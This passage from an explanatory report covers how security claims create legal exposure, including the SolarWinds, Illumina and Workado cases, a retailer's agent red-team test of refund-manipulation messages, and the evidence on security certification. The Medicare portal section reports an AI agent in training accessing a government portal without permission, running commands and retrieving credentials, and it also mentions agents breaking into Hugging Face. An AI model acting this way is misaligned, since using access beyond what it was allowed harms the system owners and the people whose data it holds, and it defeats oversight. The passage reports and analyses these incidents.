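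No court decided whether the website was misleading. The defendants asked for judgment without a trial in April 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*. On 2 July the parties told the court they had agreed a settlement in principle. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case for good, and neither side admitted wrongdoing or recovered its costs. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing doesn't explain what changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. A company would be rash to treat the dismissal as permission to exaggerate, especially since SolarWinds had agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle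 a separate shareholder suit.

A false statement about security can be expensive even without a breach. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million under the Act. The Department of Justice alleged that Illumina had sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities while falsely representing that the software met cybersecurity standards, including ISO and NIST standards. In the department's view, the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. Illumina denied the allegations. The former manager who brought the case received $1.9 million, so people who have read a company's internal files may have a financial reason to report it. MORSECORP's settlement over its inflated score was also under the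 Act.

By early December 2026, no US enforcement case about the security of an AI agent appeared to have been completed. The nearest cases concern claims about what AI can do. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Shareholders have also sued the lending platform Upstart over its statements about AI, according to Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*.

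False statements are usually easier to prove than weak security. To show that the retailer's security was unreasonable, the customer's lawyers need experts to explain what a careful company would have done, and the retailer can hire experts who disagree. Proving that a statement was false may take only one sentence from a brochure and one test record. The claim "Nobody can talk our agent into a refund" was false on the day the retailer recorded six successes in 300 attempts. The retailer could safely have written that six of 300 prepared messages succeeded in January 2027, and that attackers who adapt their wording may do better.

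An accurate statement can also mislead. The retailer had promised to send the customer its January test results, in which the lookup tool opened none of 200 forbidden orders. By the end of the month, the retailer knew that the tool treated all the customer's buyers as one person. If it had sent the results without mentioning this, the customer would have concluded that its employees' addresses were safe. The retailer therefore keeps a list of everything it tells outsiders about the agent, with the record that supports each claim, and checks the list whenever a test or an engineer reveals something new.

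### The Medicare portal and the question of notice

Companies also have to decide how soon to tell the people affected. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. An agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

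| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
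| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The two dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in the United States.

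OpenAI may not have known about the Medicare incident for the first 54 days. It found the incident while reviewing old training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The next 29 days of delay are much harder to excuse. On 5 September, more than three weeks after recording the incident, OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing how it reports such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). The government caused the last nine days of delay.

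Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised the following week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He admitted that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

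The delay did not produce an accurate notice. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement, much of which appears in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI maintained throughout that it had found no access to individual patients' records. It is still reasonable to want to wait for the facts, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a mistaken notice can later count against its sender.

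The parties also left room for dispute about what the agent had done. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. The agent might therefore not have had to break in. Three days later, OpenAI said that the model had run commands and written files on the server, which weakened this theory because an open guest entrance doesn't by itself explain those actions. At the time of Martin's article, neither side had released the agent's logs, which would have been the best evidence.

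PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks and weren't designed for incidents like this one. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations by 10 November, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty.

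The retailer can avoid most of this by sending a short first notice within a day. It should state what happened, what the retailer doesn't yet know and when the next update will come. Similarly, the GDPR generally gives companies 72 hours to notify the authority and lets them supply details in stages. The retailer should also send the notice to a named person at the customer and phone to confirm that someone has read it. The retailer writes down when it first suspected a breach, because everyone will later count from that moment.

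### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

All of this evidence is about how careful a company is, and careful companies still get attacked. Researchers can check whether being careful helps by comparing companies that meet a standard with companies that don't.

The best-known figures concern Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies five basic measures, including prompt software updates and control of user accounts. According to the government, organisations with these measures make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them. The figure usually appears without the number of companies, their sizes or their industries.

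It may also reflect selection bias, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose 1,000 careful companies each have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and 1,000 careless ones each have a 10% chance. 800 of the careful companies and 200 of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect.

| Group | Breaches among careful companies | Breaches among careless companies | Total per 1,000 |
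|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 × 2% = 16 | 200 × 10% = 20 | 36 |
| Not certified | 200 × 2% = 4 | 800 × 10% = 80 | 84 |

The certified group has 57% fewer breaches, even though the certificate did nothing. For selection alone to produce a 92% difference, the certified companies would have to be more than 12 times safer for other reasons. That seems unlikely, so the measures probably help, but this figure doesn't show how much. Insurance claims are also an imperfect count of breaches, because many small UK companies get insurance free with their certificate and some may forget they have it.

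Selection matters less when every company has to take part. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the advice firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version with hands-on testing, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. This is better evidence than the insurance figure because careless firms had to join too. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so incidents might have fallen for other reasons, particularly if the requirement followed an unusually bad year.

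In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens, Josiah Dykstra and colleagues looked for security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. They read three American standards line by line, covering tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 problems. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these problems, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. Madhavan and colleagues later used a similar method on AI guidance, but did not check their findings inside real organisations.

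The study shows that an organisation can comply fully and still have real weaknesses, including under PCI DSS, which the retailer follows. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that compliance is useless. An organisation that ignored the standards might have had all 148 problems and many more.

Studies of individual measures are more useful to a company deciding what to fix. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to have a successful attack. Companies that restricted powerful accounts were 2.92 times less likely, and those that patched promptly were 2.19 times less likely. Companies that required a second proof of identity for every remote login, administrator account and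 sensitive system were only 1.4 times less likely. The companies described their own security, and careful firms tend to do many of these things at once, so none of these figures reliably measures the effect of a single control.

The last result seems to conflict with a Microsoft study from the same year. Lucas Meyer and colleagues compared accounts that showed suspicious activity and found that a second proof of identity cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%. The difference may be partly because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. Suppose each of a company's 300 accounts has a 1% chance of takeover each year, and a second proof of identity reduces it to 0.01%. With every account protected, the company has about a 3% chance of losing at least one. If it forgets to protect ten of them, as Paradox.ai forgot its old test account, the chance is about 12%.

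No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or any other AI certificate appeared to exist by early December 2026. The certificates are too new, and few companies publish incidents involving their agents. A study would also need a large sample. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would have to follow about 1,100 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC's insurance claims may eventually provide some of the data, but an insurer that mainly covers agents it has certified has few uncertified ones to compare them with.

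A large buyer could run a better test by paying for certification at a random half of its suppliers and counting incidents at all of them. Random selection would give both halves about the same mix of careful and careless suppliers, as it did with the Gujarat factories that received randomly assigned auditors.
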